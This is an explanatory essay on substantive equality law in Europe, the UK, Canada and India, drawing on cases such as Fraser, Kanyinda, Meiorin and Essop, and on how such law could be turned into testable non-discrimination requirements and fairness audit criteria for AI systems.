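# Substantive equality law outside the United States as a source of non-discrimination requirements for AI systems

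## What equality law means by discrimination, and what a rule for a model needs

Equality law, or non-discrimination law, consists of the constitutional guarantees, statutes and court judgments that limit how governments, employers, landlords and others may treat people based on characteristics such as sex, race, religion, disability or age. Lawyers call these characteristics protected grounds. Openly treating someone worse on a protected ground is the clearest case of discrimination. Courts in Canada, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the European Union also examine rules that mention no protected ground but disadvantage one group more than another. Over several decades, they have worked out when such a rule is unlawful, and when an institution may, or must, treat groups differently.

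The same questions arise for AI systems. Organisations use them to select job applicants, set interest rates and decide benefit claims, and they can repeat old discrimination without anyone intending it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its earlier admission files. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because staff had done the same in the earlier decisions. To rule this out, a developer has to specify what a model must do in terms that somebody else can test. Equality law is an obvious source for such rules, but an awkward one, because judges developed it to settle particular disputes, on evidence, after the event.

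### Formal and substantive equality

*Law: Fairness and Discrimination*, an online chapter for computer scientists adapted from a 2023 paper by Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues, gives the example of a police force that hires nobody shorter than 1.70 metres. On the formal view, equality means treating like cases alike, regardless of group membership. The height rule satisfies this, because a man and a woman who are both 1.68 metres tall are both rejected. On the substantive view, equality depends on a rule's actual effects on groups, given their existing disadvantage. The height rule is then a problem because it excludes a large majority of women. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, considered a Greek rule of exactly this kind in *Kalliri* (2017). It doubted that all police work requires that height, and suggested that tests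 of physical ability could achieve the same aim and disadvantage women less.

The formal idea that likes should be treated alike goes back to Aristotle, and its weak point is deciding who counts as alike. MacKinnon (2011), in *Substantive Equality*, shows that it can give opposite answers to the same question. A law against same-sex marriage treats men and women identically, since neither may marry a person of their own sex, but it also treats them differently, since each could marry their chosen partner if not for their own sex. MacKinnon also argues that the approach fails worst where inequality is deepest. In 1971 the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho rule that preferred men as administrators of estates, partly, on MacKinnon's reading, because women could be presumed to be reasonably educated in business. If Idaho had kept all its women illiterate, the rule would have matched the facts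 and survived as rational. A model that learns to predict existing outcomes has much the same defect.

European human rights law has moved from one view towards the other, as two cases from the European Court of Human Rights show. This court sits in Strasbourg and is separate from the EU's court. In *Abdulaziz* (1985), the applicants argued that new British immigration rules, though identical for everyone, mostly kept out people from the New Commonwealth and Pakistan. The court held that this effect came from who happened to want to immigrate and did not make the rules racist. In *Thlimmenos* (2000), Greece had barred everyone with a criminal conviction from accountancy, including a man whose crime was refusing military service on religious grounds. The court held that a state also discriminates when it fails, without good reason, to treat people differently when their situations differ significantly.

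### Fredman's four aims and MacKinnon's objection

If effects matter, we have to say which effects and why. In *Emerging from the Shadows*, Sandra Fredman gives substantive equality four aims instead of reducing it to a single goal such as equal results or dignity.

- Redressing disadvantage. This means mainly poverty and lost opportunity, but it includes subordination and imbalances of power. An institution cannot satisfy it by taking a benefit away from the better-off group, because that redresses nothing.
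- Countering stigma, stereotyping, prejudice and violence. People can suffer these whatever their income.
- Giving a voice to groups that elected officials can afford to ignore, and ending their social exclusion.
- Accommodating difference, if necessary by changing institutions, so that nobody has to conform to the dominant group's norms as the price of equal treatment.

The aims can conflict, and Fredman wants each to moderate the others, with none automatically overriding the rest. A welfare benefit may relieve poverty while humiliating those who claim it. Equal hourly pay for part-time staff helps women, who hold most part-time jobs, but doesn't change the division of housework that led them to take those jobs.

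MacKinnon thinks that lists of this sort start in the wrong place, and argued against Fredman's in a published exchange in 2016. MacKinnon sees the core of inequality as hierarchy, a social ranking of groups that exists before any law or decision. Material loss and loss of dignity are consequences and signs of that ranking. On this view, a court should first ask what the particular inequality consists of and whether the facts are an instance of it. A court cannot answer these questions from numbers alone. Most people sold for sex are women and most pimps are men, and a count makes these look like matching imbalances, although one group is exploiting the other. In a later essay, *Equality*, MacKinnon (2020) adds that a hierarchy must be systemic, cumulative and structural, and that courts can assess the evidence for it.

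Fredman's and MacKinnon's approaches are closer than they sound, since Fredman's first aim already covers subordination. They differ more in how easily a tester could use them. Fredman's aims suggest separate things to look for in a model's behaviour, such as who gets the loan, whether the reply contains a stereotype, and whether the system works for a user who writes in a second language. Answering MacKinnon's question requires knowledge of the society around the model, which a tester can't get from the model's outputs, however many they collect. But her question explains more directly than Fredman's list why a gap of the same size can be serious for one group and trivial for another.

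### The legal definitions

Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected ground. In *Boyraz v Turkey* (2014), which Fredman discusses, a state electricity company refused a woman a post as a security officer because the post was for men. To establish direct discrimination, a claimant needs a comparator, the person or group with whom their treatment is compared. EU law accepts a hypothetical comparator, so a woman who applied alone can ask how the employer would have treated a man. Some scholars would do without comparators. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) cites Moreau's view that the wrong in discrimination concerns liberty, so identifying it needs no comparison. MacKinnon worries that the comparator is usually whoever is already at the top.

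Under EU law an employer can excuse direct discrimination only through a few exceptions written into the statutes. The European Court of Human Rights considers other justifications, but requires very weighty reasons for treating people differently because of their sex. Turkey lost a sex discrimination case there despite arguing that the job involved night shifts, firearms and physical force.

Indirect discrimination, which Canadian courts call adverse effects discrimination, covers the height rule. The standard EU definition is in *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which concerns racial and ethnic origin. Other directives repeat it with small changes for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Article 2 of the directive has the following parts.

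- "An apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice." A written policy qualifies, and so does a habit. In a model the criterion may be the thing it learns to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, that choice counts against them even where they do the job better.
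- "Would put." The verb is conditional, so a claimant can challenge a rule on the harm it is liable to do. That suits testing before release.
- "Persons of a racial or ethnic origin." This is the protected ground. EU directives list their grounds, and the list shrinks outside employment: for goods and services it contains only race or ethnic origin and sex. Income is on neither list. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list, ending in "other status".
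- "At a particular disadvantage compared with other persons." Here the comparison is between groups. The directive sets no figure for how large the disadvantage must be.
- Unless "objectively justified by a legitimate aim", with means that are "appropriate and necessary". This is the defence of justification. A police force may want officers who can restrain a suspect. It must then show that a height limit serves the purpose and that nothing less harmful would do.

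Nearly all the difficulty is in the last two elements. According to *Law: Fairness and Discrimination*, EU judges assess disadvantage in context and do not consistently rely on statistics. They also weigh justification case by case, and their past judgments are too few and too varied to determine the outcome of a new case. Their firmest rule is that the defendant must use a less discriminatory means of achieving the same aim if one exists.

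The outcome of a discrimination case often depends on who has to prove it. If a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof shifts, and the other side must prove there was none. The burden did not shift in *Ciorcan v Romania* (2015), where thirteen police officers went to serve Roma residents with a summons that could have been posted. The Strasbourg court had earlier refused to shift the burden in cases of alleged racist violence, and the government relied on that refusal. Fredman argues that the court should have made the government show that it delivered summonses in the same way to people who were not Roma. A person whom a model has turned down is in a similar position to those residents, because someone else holds the records that would settle the matter.

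Proxies are features that stand in for a protected ground without being protected themselves. Amazon developed a CV-screening model that penalised phrases indicating, for example, membership of a women's chess team. The company says it never used the model. *Law: Fairness and Discrimination* suggests that if Amazon had used it in the EU, a court could have treated the case as indirect discrimination, or as direct discrimination if it found the penalised phrases inextricably linked with sex. The distinction matters because only indirect discrimination allows a general defence of justification. The EU's court has so far not explicitly recognised intersectional discrimination, which comes from a combination of grounds such as race and sex.

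Equality law sometimes requires different treatment. The European Union directive on equal treatment in employment, 2000/78/EC, refers to an employer's duty to take appropriate measures to remove disadvantages that a rule creates for disabled people. Remedial differentiation, which means treating groups differently to correct disadvantage, is called positive action in the EU, restitutionary measures in South Africa and ameliorative programs in Canada. It must be justified under formal equality because it uses a protected characteristic, but it can be part of what equality means under substantive equality. Fredman therefore sees a drawback in the EU's flat ban on justifying direct discrimination, and would prefer a strict standard of justification that still allowed differentiation aimed at equality.

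### The American contrast

American law has a related doctrine, disparate impact, which the US Supreme Court introduced in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and British and EU law later adopted. The American doctrine rests on particular statutes, because the US Constitution's equality clause prohibits only intentional discrimination, and it relies much more on numbers than British and EU law do. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women falls below that threshold, because the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. MacKinnon dismisses this as "nose-counting", while *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) says the doctrine is partly grounded in substantive equality. Federal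 enforcement has since shrunk. In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its own rules for bodies that receive federal money. Private claimants can still sue for disparate impact in employment, because Congress wrote the doctrine into the employment statute in 1991 and neither step repealed that statute.

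### The parts of a rule for a model

A judge applies these definitions to one dispute with both sides present, but a rule for a model has to be written in advance, cover a great many conversations or applications, and be usable by testers who never meet the people affected. The rule needs two documents. A behavioural requirement states in writing what a model must, may or must not do in a given situation. An audit criterion sets a measurable condition that a tester uses to decide whether the model meets the requirement. Together they must settle five things. The example below and its threshold are invented.

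| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | When the rule applies | A letting agent asks the model to rank applicants for a flat |
| Conduct | What the model must, may or must not do | It must not rank an applicant lower because of a name that suggests an ethnic origin |
| Measure | What the tester records | Change in rank when only the name changes, over 2,000 applications |
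| Threshold | How much difference is too much | An average shift of more than 0.2 places in a field of twenty |
| Person responsible | Who must test, and who must act on a failure | The developer before release, the agency once real applicants are involved |

The rule "The model must not discriminate" specifies none of the five. Equality law helps most with the situation and the conduct, but little with the threshold. *Law: Fairness and Discrimination* warns computer scientists that they will not find a fairness metric and a cut-off value in EU statutes. Anyone who enters 0.2 as the threshold in the table is making a policy decision and should take responsibility for it.

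Responsibility is also harder to assign than in the height case, where one police force wrote the rule and applied it. The developer is the organisation that builds a model, and the deployer is the one that uses it on people. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a deployer often adopts a system after others have made many of the important choices, and that the effects of those choices may appear only in use. A letting agency, for example, cannot inspect the training data, and the developer never sees who gets the flat. One model may also serve deployers in several countries whose rules conflict.

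### Three ways to measure

The measure in an audit criterion usually comes from one of three families of test, and the height rule shows how they differ. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 80 of the men and 20 of the women are tall enough. Suppose also that half of each group would make good officers, and that height is unrelated to who would.

The test of equal selection rates, which computer scientists call demographic parity, requires that the same share of each group succeed. The height rule selects 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.25, so it fails badly. The test needs no information about who deserved to succeed, which is useful where past judgments of merit are suspect but a weakness where the groups differ in something the job really requires. A refinement called conditional demographic disparity compares the groups after sorting people by a factor thought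 to be legitimate. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) examines both measures and concedes that neither the law nor fair machine-learning practice solves the problem of social bias today.

Equal error rates require a system to make mistakes equally often in each group. The height rule fails this test too, since it wrongly rejects 10 of the 50 capable men and 40 of the 50 capable women. We can tell only because the example stipulates who is capable. A real police force that had always applied the rule would have no records of short officers, so it could not count the capable applicants it had turned away. The Amazon model shows a related danger. It may have been no less accurate for women than for men if accuracy means agreement with the company's past hiring, but that hiring had mostly favoured men.

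Equal error rates and equal selection rates also conflict. Let p be the share of a group that is truly qualified, t the share of qualified people the system accepts, and f the share of unqualified people it accepts. The selection rate is p × t + (1 − p) × f. If two groups have the same t and f, their selection rates differ by the gap in p multiplied by (t − f). Suppose t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and half of one group and 30 per cent of the other are qualified. The system accepts 45 per cent of the first group and 31 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.69, which is below four-fifths even though the error rates are identical. The gap closes only if p is the same for both groups or the system accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* looks for a way out of such conflicts in egalitarian theory, and so considers the social conditions that made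 the groups differ.

A paired test changes only the protected characteristic in an input and compares the outputs. It comes closest to the legal idea of direct discrimination, with the altered copy serving as the hypothetical comparator. It is easy to run on a language model, since the tester only has to swap a name or a pronoun and resubmit the text, but names can also suggest age or social class. A more serious problem is that the test misses the height rule's effect on women. The rule rejects an application from a woman of 1.68 metres, and still rejects it when "woman" is changed to "man". It therefore passes every paired test, even though it turns away four women in five.

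## Canada: police pensions, subsidised daycare and discrimination by effect

In December 1997 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, began letting two members share one full-time job. Most of those who shared jobs were women with children, and some later learned that job-sharing had reduced their pensions. The pension rules did not mention sex, so a paired test that changed only an officer's sex would have shown no difference, as with the height rule. But in *Fraser v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2020), six of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges held that the rules discriminated against women.

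Three retired officers brought the case under section 15(1) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution. The section guarantees equality without discrimination and lists race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age, and mental or physical disability. Judges can add similar ("analogous") grounds, and have added citizenship, marital status and sexual orientation. The Charter binds only governments, while federal and provincial human rights statutes cover private employers and landlords, so a ministry and a bank that deployed the same model would face different laws. Courts reason in a similar way under the Charter and the statutes.

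### Andrews and the two-step test

The Supreme Court of Canada first interpreted section 15 in *Andrews* (1989), a challenge to British Columbia's rule that only Canadian citizens could practise law. The province's appeal court had taken the formal view of equality. Justice McIntyre called that approach "seriously deficient", as the Court recalled in *Fraser*, and defined discrimination by its effect. He held that a distinction based on personal characteristics is discriminatory if it burdens a group or withholds opportunities open to others, whether or not anyone intended that effect. He accepted that many legal distinctions are not discriminatory.

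Later judgments turned this into a test with two steps. A claimant must show that a law or government action:

1. creates a distinction based on a protected ground, either on its face or in its impact; and
2. imposes a burden or denies a benefit in a way that reinforces, perpetuates or exacerbates disadvantage.

The government must then justify the breach under section 1 of the Charter. It has to show that the law pursues a pressing and substantial objective, helps to achieve it, limits the right as little as possible, and does more good than harm.

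*Weatherall* (1993) shows why the second step matters. Male prisoners complained that female guards could frisk them, while male guards could not frisk women. The rule distinguished openly by sex, so a paired test would have flagged it. The Court found no discrimination, because men have a history of violence against women that women do not have against men, and a search by a guard of the other sex therefore affects women differently and often more severely.

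### The officers who shared jobs

Joanne Fraser, Allison Pilgrim and Colleen Fox took maternity leave in the early to mid 1990s and then struggled to combine full-time police work with childcare. The force offered no part-time work until the job-sharing programme began. Its pension plan let members buy credit for some gaps in their service, so an officer who had taken unpaid leave, or even been suspended, could still build up a full pension. Job-sharers could not, because the plan classed them as part-time. An officer who stopped work for a time could therefore end up with a better pension than one who worked reduced hours.

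The officers lost twice before they reached the Supreme Court. The first judge found too little evidence that job-sharing was worse than unpaid leave. According to HRLSC's *Supreme Court of Canada clarifies the law on adverse effect discrimination*, a summary by an Ontario legal support centre, the judge also attributed the women's pension loss to their own choice to share a job. The Federal Court of Appeal also rejected the claim at step one because, as Koshan and Watson Hamilton (2020) explain, it saw no adverse distinction based on a protected ground.

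Justice Abella, writing for the Supreme Court majority, held that both lower courts had misunderstood the law on choice. A rule can discriminate even when it applies because of a person's choice, and women's larger share of childcare had shaped the choice to job-share. On step one, most job-sharers were women, although most of the force was male. During one period every job-sharer was a woman, and most gave childcare as their reason. On step two, the loss of pension continued a long-standing source of economic disadvantage for women. The government failed to justify the rule because it could name no pressing reason for refusing job-sharers the credits.

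Watson Hamilton, a law professor at the University of Calgary, counts *Fraser* as the third claim of discrimination by effect to succeed under section 15(1) since it came into force in 1985, and the first in twenty-two years. Earlier claimants had usually failed for lack of proof, so Abella's account of the evidence, in paragraphs 56 to 63 of the judgment, has mattered as much as the result.

### What counts as proof

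Abella described two kinds of evidence. One covers the physical, social or cultural barriers that members of the group face. It can come from the claimant, from experts or through judicial notice, where a judge accepts a well-known fact without proof. Claimants use it to connect membership of the group with whatever the rule penalises. In *Simpsons-Sears* (1985), for example, a department store required staff to work some Saturdays, and a Seventh-day Adventist employee could show that her faith forbade it. Abella warned that researchers may have neglected problems that mainly affect certain groups, so some claimants will have to rely on their own testimony.

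The other kind of evidence shows what the rule, or one very like it, has done in practice. Statistics help most when a rule harms some people inside the group and some outside it. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to say how large the disparity must be, so Canada has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule. Abella wrote that there is "no universal measure" and that the Court should not craft rigid rules. The statistics should show a statistically significant pattern, and their weight depends on their quality and the method used to produce them.

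Ideally a claimant brings both kinds of evidence, since each can offset the other's weaknesses. Evidence about a group may amount to a "web of instinct" if it is too remote from the actual workplace, and statistics alone can mislead. But neither kind is compulsory. A rule that penalises pregnancy obviously affects women, and a claimant doesn't need a survey to prove it. Clear and consistent figures can also be enough, even if nobody knows why the disparity arises. On this last point Abella followed Fredman, who argues that the claimant has to prove the unequal effect itself, and the UK Supreme Court, which had said the same in *Essop* (2017), a case about a promotion exam.

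Under the judgment, claimants also do not have to prove that the legislature meant to harm them, that the rule affects every member of the group, or that the rule created the social barriers that make it harmful. This would help someone challenging a language model, because its developers often cannot explain why its answers differ between groups, and under *Fraser* that would not be a defence.

India's Supreme Court adopted the *Fraser* test in *Lieutenant Colonel Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021). The Indian army had long kept women out of permanent commissions. When it considered them, it applied a medical standard that their male colleagues had been required to meet at a younger age. The court held that the standard indirectly discriminated against women, even though it was the same for both sexes.

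### Fitness tests and interpreters

Some rules impose a barrier, while others fail to provide something that only one group needs. *Meiorin* (1999) concerned a rule of the first kind. Tawney Meiorin had fought forest fires for British Columbia for three years when the province introduced a new aerobic fitness standard. She passed three other fitness tests but failed the aerobic one and lost her job. On their first attempts, 65 to 70 per cent of male applicants passed the new tests, compared with 35 per cent of female applicants. Most women, unlike most men, could not have met the aerobic standard even with training.

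The Court found discrimination under the province's human rights statute and set out what an employer must prove to keep such a standard. The employer must have adopted it for a purpose connected to the job, in an honest belief that the work required it. The standard must also be reasonably necessary, meaning that the employer could not accommodate people like the claimant without undue hardship. Cost and safety both count as hardship, but the word "undue" implies that the employer has to bear some hardship. The province failed because it could not show that a firefighter needed this level of aerobic fitness to do the job safely.

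Under the earlier case law, an employer could keep a neutral rule if it tried to accommodate the individuals the rule hurt. Since *Meiorin*, the duty to accommodate also requires the employer to defend the rule itself. For example, a company might use a model that scores recorded interviews partly on how fluently applicants speak, which disadvantages people who stammer. The company could offer them a written interview, but under *Meiorin* it would also have to explain why it scores fluency at all.

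*Eldridge* (1997) concerned British Columbia's failure to pay for sign-language interpreters in its public health system. The province paid for them for no one, but only deaf patients needed them to talk to their doctors. The Court held that deaf patients received worse care than hearing patients and that the province had to provide interpreters where effective communication required them. It put the cost at about 150,000 dollars, a tiny fraction of the health budget. Later claimants have relied on the Court's principle that a government need not offer a particular benefit but must provide any benefit it does offer without discrimination.

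As the Supreme Court of Canada noted in *Fraser*, claimants can therefore prove disproportionate impact by showing either that a group loses out more often or that what it receives is worse. Both kinds of impact can occur with language models. A model that ranks job applicants may reject one group more often. A medical assistant that replies to everyone but makes more mistakes when a patient writes in Punjabi is closer to *Eldridge*, and counting refusals would not reveal the problem.

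### Daycare for refugee claimants

The Supreme Court of Canada returned to the two-step test in *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda*, decided on 6 March 2026. Bijou Cibuabua Kanyinda arrived from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in October 2018 with three young children and asked for refugee protection. While she waited, she obtained a work permit and approached three daycare centres about subsidised places. They refused her because the Quebec regulation listing who qualified left out people still awaiting a decision on refugee status. It covered citizens, permanent residents, recognised refugees, temporary foreign workers and some foreign students. In 2020 a subsidised place cost 8.35 dollars a day, while an unsubsidised one averaged 38 dollars. Kanyinda got her refugee status in January 2021.

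The regulation excluded male and female claimants alike, but Justice Karakatsanis, writing for six of the nine judges, held that it created a distinction based on sex because women do more of the childcare and so lose more work when they cannot afford daycare. Her evidence of women's situation came from earlier judgments about their working lives and from a report by Jill Hanley, a professor of social work. Hanley drew on existing research and three of her own projects, one of which included interviews with 19 mothers who had had precarious immigration status. Karakatsanis's evidence of the regulation's effects came from Hanley's survey of 325 refugee claimants. Every respondent with a child under six who blamed the cost of daycare for being out of work was a woman. Only a fifth of respondents had family in the Montreal region who might have helped with the children.

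The case also matters for intersectional discrimination. Refugee-claimant status was not a protected ground, and the regulation did not exclude women in general. The majority could see who bore the harm only by looking at sex and immigration status together. Justice Rowe agreed that the regulation discriminated by sex, but objected to considering combined disadvantages at step one. He feared that judges would use them to protect "hybridized" grounds that the Charter does not recognise. Karakatsanis replied that a claim must always be tied to a protected ground, here sex, and that the women's other circumstances help to show how the rule affects them. Chief Justice Wagner would have recognised refugee-claimant status as a protected ground.

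At step two, the majority described how a newcomer who goes two years without affordable daycare can lose skills and savings, acquire a gap in her work history, have to give up studying, and have less chance to learn French. Quebec said it wanted to reserve subsidies for people with a sufficient link to the province. The majority saw no rational connection between that aim and the exclusion, since temporary workers and foreign students qualified. Rowe thought the connection rational, because some claimants will not stay, but found that the severe harm outweighed the speculative benefits. The Court added refugee claimants to the list of those eligible, an outcome that eight judges reached by three lines of reasoning.

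### The dissents and the problem of cause

The dissenters in *Fraser* argued that the pension plan had not caused the women's disadvantage. Justices Brown and Rowe saw nothing discriminatory in a pension that reflected the hours a person worked. They said the majority had made substantive equality so flexible that legislators could not know in advance what it required. Justice Côté argued that the plan disadvantaged people who care for children, of either sex, and that caregiving is not a protected ground. The majority replied that a law can discriminate by building on an inequality it did not create, and that a rule which harms only some women can still discriminate by sex.

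The Court moved closer to the position of *Fraser*'s critics in *R. v. Sharma* (2022). Parliament had abolished conditional sentences, which offenders serve in the community, for certain serious offences. Cheyenne Sharma, an Indigenous woman, argued that this affected Indigenous offenders most, because Canadian law requires judges to look for alternatives to prison with particular attention to their circumstances. The Court rejected the claim at step one by five votes to four. It held that a claimant must show that the law "created or contributed to" the disproportionate impact, and that the history of Indigenous people's over-imprisonment was not enough. Statistics showing that the change had sent Indigenous offenders to prison disproportionately for those offences might have been enough.

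Several scholars, including Watson Hamilton and Koshan, concluded that *Sharma* had made step one harder to satisfy. In *Kanyinda* the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada denied this. Karakatsanis noted that the *Sharma* judges had said they were not altering the test. The law need only be one cause of the impact, and a court may infer the link without direct proof. But Karakatsanis had written the dissent in *Sharma*, and none of the six judges in the *Kanyinda* majority had been in the majority there. The Court is applying the same wording more generously than it did in 2022.

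Côté, the only dissenter in *Kanyinda*, thought that the regulation distinguished between two groups of women by immigration status, not between women and men. She also thought the majority's reasoning was circular. If a government programme helps only some women, the others remain worse off than the men around them because it has not reached them, and so the programme itself appears to discriminate by sex. Governments might then decide to help nobody. Karakatsanis answered with the principle from *Eldridge*, and added that helping one group of women is no defence to a claim by another. Section 15(2), which protects programmes for disadvantaged groups and which the Court interpreted in *Kapp* (2008), does not shield every such programme from challenge. Step two also weakens the circularity objection, because women left out of a programme that excluded high earners would struggle to show that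 it deepened their disadvantage.

Côté's criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. She calculated how many respondents supported the finding that every affected parent was a woman. Of 325 respondents, 174 had children with them in Quebec, and about 100 of those had a child under six. About 62 of those parents were out of work, and a quarter of them, 15 or 16 people, blamed the cost of daycare. Côté doubted that so few people could support any conclusion. She also objected that Hanley had not broken down each category by sex.

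The missing breakdown is the more serious flaw. If half of the parents in the survey were women, chance alone would produce fifteen women out of fifteen about once in 33,000 tries, but if nine in ten were women, it would do so about one time in five. The majority does not address this calculation, reasoning instead that the law does not require statistics and that the survey only supplemented decades of findings about women and childcare. That is a fair reading of *Fraser*, but it also means that the survey proves less than the general evidence, even though it seems to be the most specific evidence in the case.

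Finally, Côté objected that the regulation had left the women no worse off than before. For a single parent with one child and an income of 27,500 dollars, a tax credit cut the price of an unsubsidised place from 38 dollars a day to 9.66 dollars, only 1.31 dollars more than a subsidised one. The majority replied that the credit eased the burden but did not remove it. Refugee claimants did not receive the credit in advance, so a mother without savings still had to pay the full price first.

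This disagreement stems from different baselines. Côté compared the women with their own position before Quebec subsidised daycare, and the majority compared them with parents who now receive it. The word "perpetuating" in step two supports the majority's baseline, since a rule can perpetuate a disadvantage without making it worse. *Sharma* supports Côté's, because the Court held there that a law does not breach section 15(1) merely by leaving an existing gap unchanged. An auditor has to choose between the same baselines. A benefits chatbot that works well in French and badly in Lingala leaves Lingala speakers no worse off than before it existed, but further behind French speakers.

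### What an auditor could measure

Step one is largely measurable, and some of it is easier to measure in a model than in a pension plan. Suppose a hypothetical hiring model marks down part-time work, as the RCMP's pension plan did. It assesses 4,000 women and 6,000 men, of whom 1,200 women and 300 men have worked part-time. The model accepts 40 per cent of applicants who have worked part-time and 60 per cent of the rest.

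It therefore accepts 54 per cent of the women and 59 per cent of the men, a ratio of 0.92, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the *Fraser* majority looked first at who was burdened by the rule. In this example, 80 per cent of those burdened are women, although women make up only 40 per cent of applicants. Both calculations are correct, but an audit criterion that specified only the ratio of selection rates would miss this disparity. A tester can also examine cause in a way Sharma could not, by removing part-time work from the applications and running the model again. If the gap between men and women disappears, the penalty for part-time work was producing it.

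Abella's requirement of statistical significance transfers less well. With 1,000 applications in the same proportions, chance would produce a gap of five points or more about one time in eight, and a court might dismiss it. With 10,000, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times. Courts have to work with the employees or claimants who exist, whereas a tester can generate applications until even a trivial difference becomes significant. An audit criterion therefore also needs a minimum gap size, and the Court refused to specify one.

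A tester must also decide which groups to compare. *Kanyinda* supports looking at combinations such as sex with immigration status, but the number of combinations grows quickly as characteristics are added. A tester who checks twenty unrelated subgroups, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Evidence about people's situation can narrow the choice before testing starts, as childcare research did by pointing to mothers among refugee claimants. In *Ewert* (2018), a case about prison risk scores, the Court took up the separate question of whether an organisation must look for gaps at all.

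Testing the model cannot settle step two, which asks whether a penalty deepens a disadvantage. If the hiring model marked down a year of military service, it might hurt mostly men, and the figures could look exactly like those for part-time work. Answering that question for either penalty requires knowing who does unpaid care, what rejected applicants can do next, and how employers have treated the group. An audit could require people who know the group to assess these points in writing, alongside the numbers. For part-time work, they could use labour-force surveys and interviews with rejected applicants, much as Hanley did with refugee mothers in Quebec.

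## A promotion exam and school placement tests: group gaps that nobody can explain

In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), older and minority ethnic civil servants failed a promotion exam disproportionately often. Nobody could explain the disparity, unlike in *Fraser*, where the officers could say why their pension rules hurt women. The UK Supreme Court held that the civil servants could still claim indirect discrimination.

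### The Core Skills Assessment

From 2007 to 2013, Home Office staff who wanted promotion to certain management grades had to pass the Core Skills Assessment, a general test that was the same for every post. In 2010 a firm of occupational psychologists working for the Home Office reported that the pass rate for minority ethnic candidates was 40.3 per cent of the rate for white candidates, and the pass rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4 per cent of the rate for younger candidates. If half of the white candidates passed, for example, about a fifth of the minority ethnic candidates did. Both ratios are about half of the American four-fifths threshold. If the groups had been equally likely to pass, chance would have produced gaps this large about once in a thousand times.

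The Court of Appeal's judgment, *Home Office (UK Border Agency) v Essop & Ors* (Employment Cases Update, 2015), explains how the psychologists chose the groups. They divided candidates at age 35 because this gave the most even split, 698 younger and 628 older. They had a detailed breakdown of ethnicity but pooled all non-white candidates to make the sample larger. That made the result more reliable, but it would hide any difference between, say, Black and Asian candidates.

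Forty-nine staff who had failed the test brought claims. The Home Office argued that they had to prove both why their group did worse and that each of them had failed for that reason. An employment judge agreed, an appeal tribunal disagreed, and the Court of Appeal sided with the Home Office. All five judges of the UK Supreme Court then sided with the staff.

### What a claimant has to prove

Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, reviewed the British and EU definitions of indirect discrimination since 1975 and noted that none required a claimant to explain the group's disadvantage. The explanation is often obvious, as with a height rule, but she gave chess as an example where it is not. Women have lower average chess grades for reasons that are not generally agreed, yet an employer who required a high grade would still put them at a disadvantage.

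A claimant does have to prove that the rule caused the disadvantage. The reason the rule affects one group more can be genetic or social, or it can be another rule. Mr Homer, who worked for West Yorkshire Police, needed a law degree for promotion but was too close to retirement age to finish one. Removing either the degree requirement or the retirement age would have solved his problem, and neither had to be unlawful in itself.

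As in *Fraser*, the rule need not hurt everyone in the group. Many older and minority ethnic candidates passed the Home Office's test. Hale thought that if every such candidate had failed, the case would have been closer to direct discrimination, because the test would have been a proxy for race or age.

Hale accepted statistics as a normal way to prove a group's disadvantage, but noted that a correlation is not a causal link. With an exam, the difference matters less than it might seem, because failing is what blocks the promotion, and the same is true of a model with a cut-off score.

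### Whether the individual lost out

Section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 follows the EU definition but adds that the rule must put the claimant at "that disadvantage", meaning the disadvantage their group suffers. The Home Office asked how anyone could know that Mr Essop had suffered the same disadvantage as his group without knowing what had caused it.

The answer depends on how we define the disadvantage. If it is a greater risk of failing, every older candidate suffers it, including those who pass. Hale instead defined it as failing itself, which only those who fail suffer. On that definition, the individual has suffered the same disadvantage that the group is more likely to suffer.

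The Home Office also warned that undeserving claimants would benefit from the claims of deserving ones. Hale replied that an employer can show that the test did not harm a particular candidate, who may have failed because he did not prepare, went to the wrong place or left the tasks unfinished. The employer can also justify the test itself.

This rebuttal is much harder to use when nobody knows the cause. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr S Essop & Others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2014), the Home Office's barrister gave the example of a rule requiring full-time work, which disadvantages women with children but not a woman who wants time for a hobby. Mr Justice Langstaff answered that everyone knows why that rule hurts women, so an employer can tell the two apart, but the employer in *Essop* could not. He also rejected the argument that a candidate had scored so badly that he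 would have failed any fair test, since nobody could assess this without first isolating the feature that caused the gap. Hale did not address that last point. Langstaff would have allowed a tribunal to reduce a weak candidate's compensation.

The UK Supreme Court did not decide whether the test was justified. According to *Seven-year legal battle brings discrimination victory for dozens of civil servants*, by the union Prospect, a tribunal had already decided that it was not, in a 2012 claim by Prospect member Graham Dean, who failed the test four times although his managers had commended him for promotion. The Home Office settled the later claims in 2019 for £1,078,000, without admitting liability. On the last working day before the final hearing, it disclosed a 2013 internal report which said that the department had never checked whether the test picked the most effective candidates, according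 to the claimants' barristers in Garden Court Chambers' *Essop & Others v Home Office landmark indirect race and age discrimination claims* (2019).

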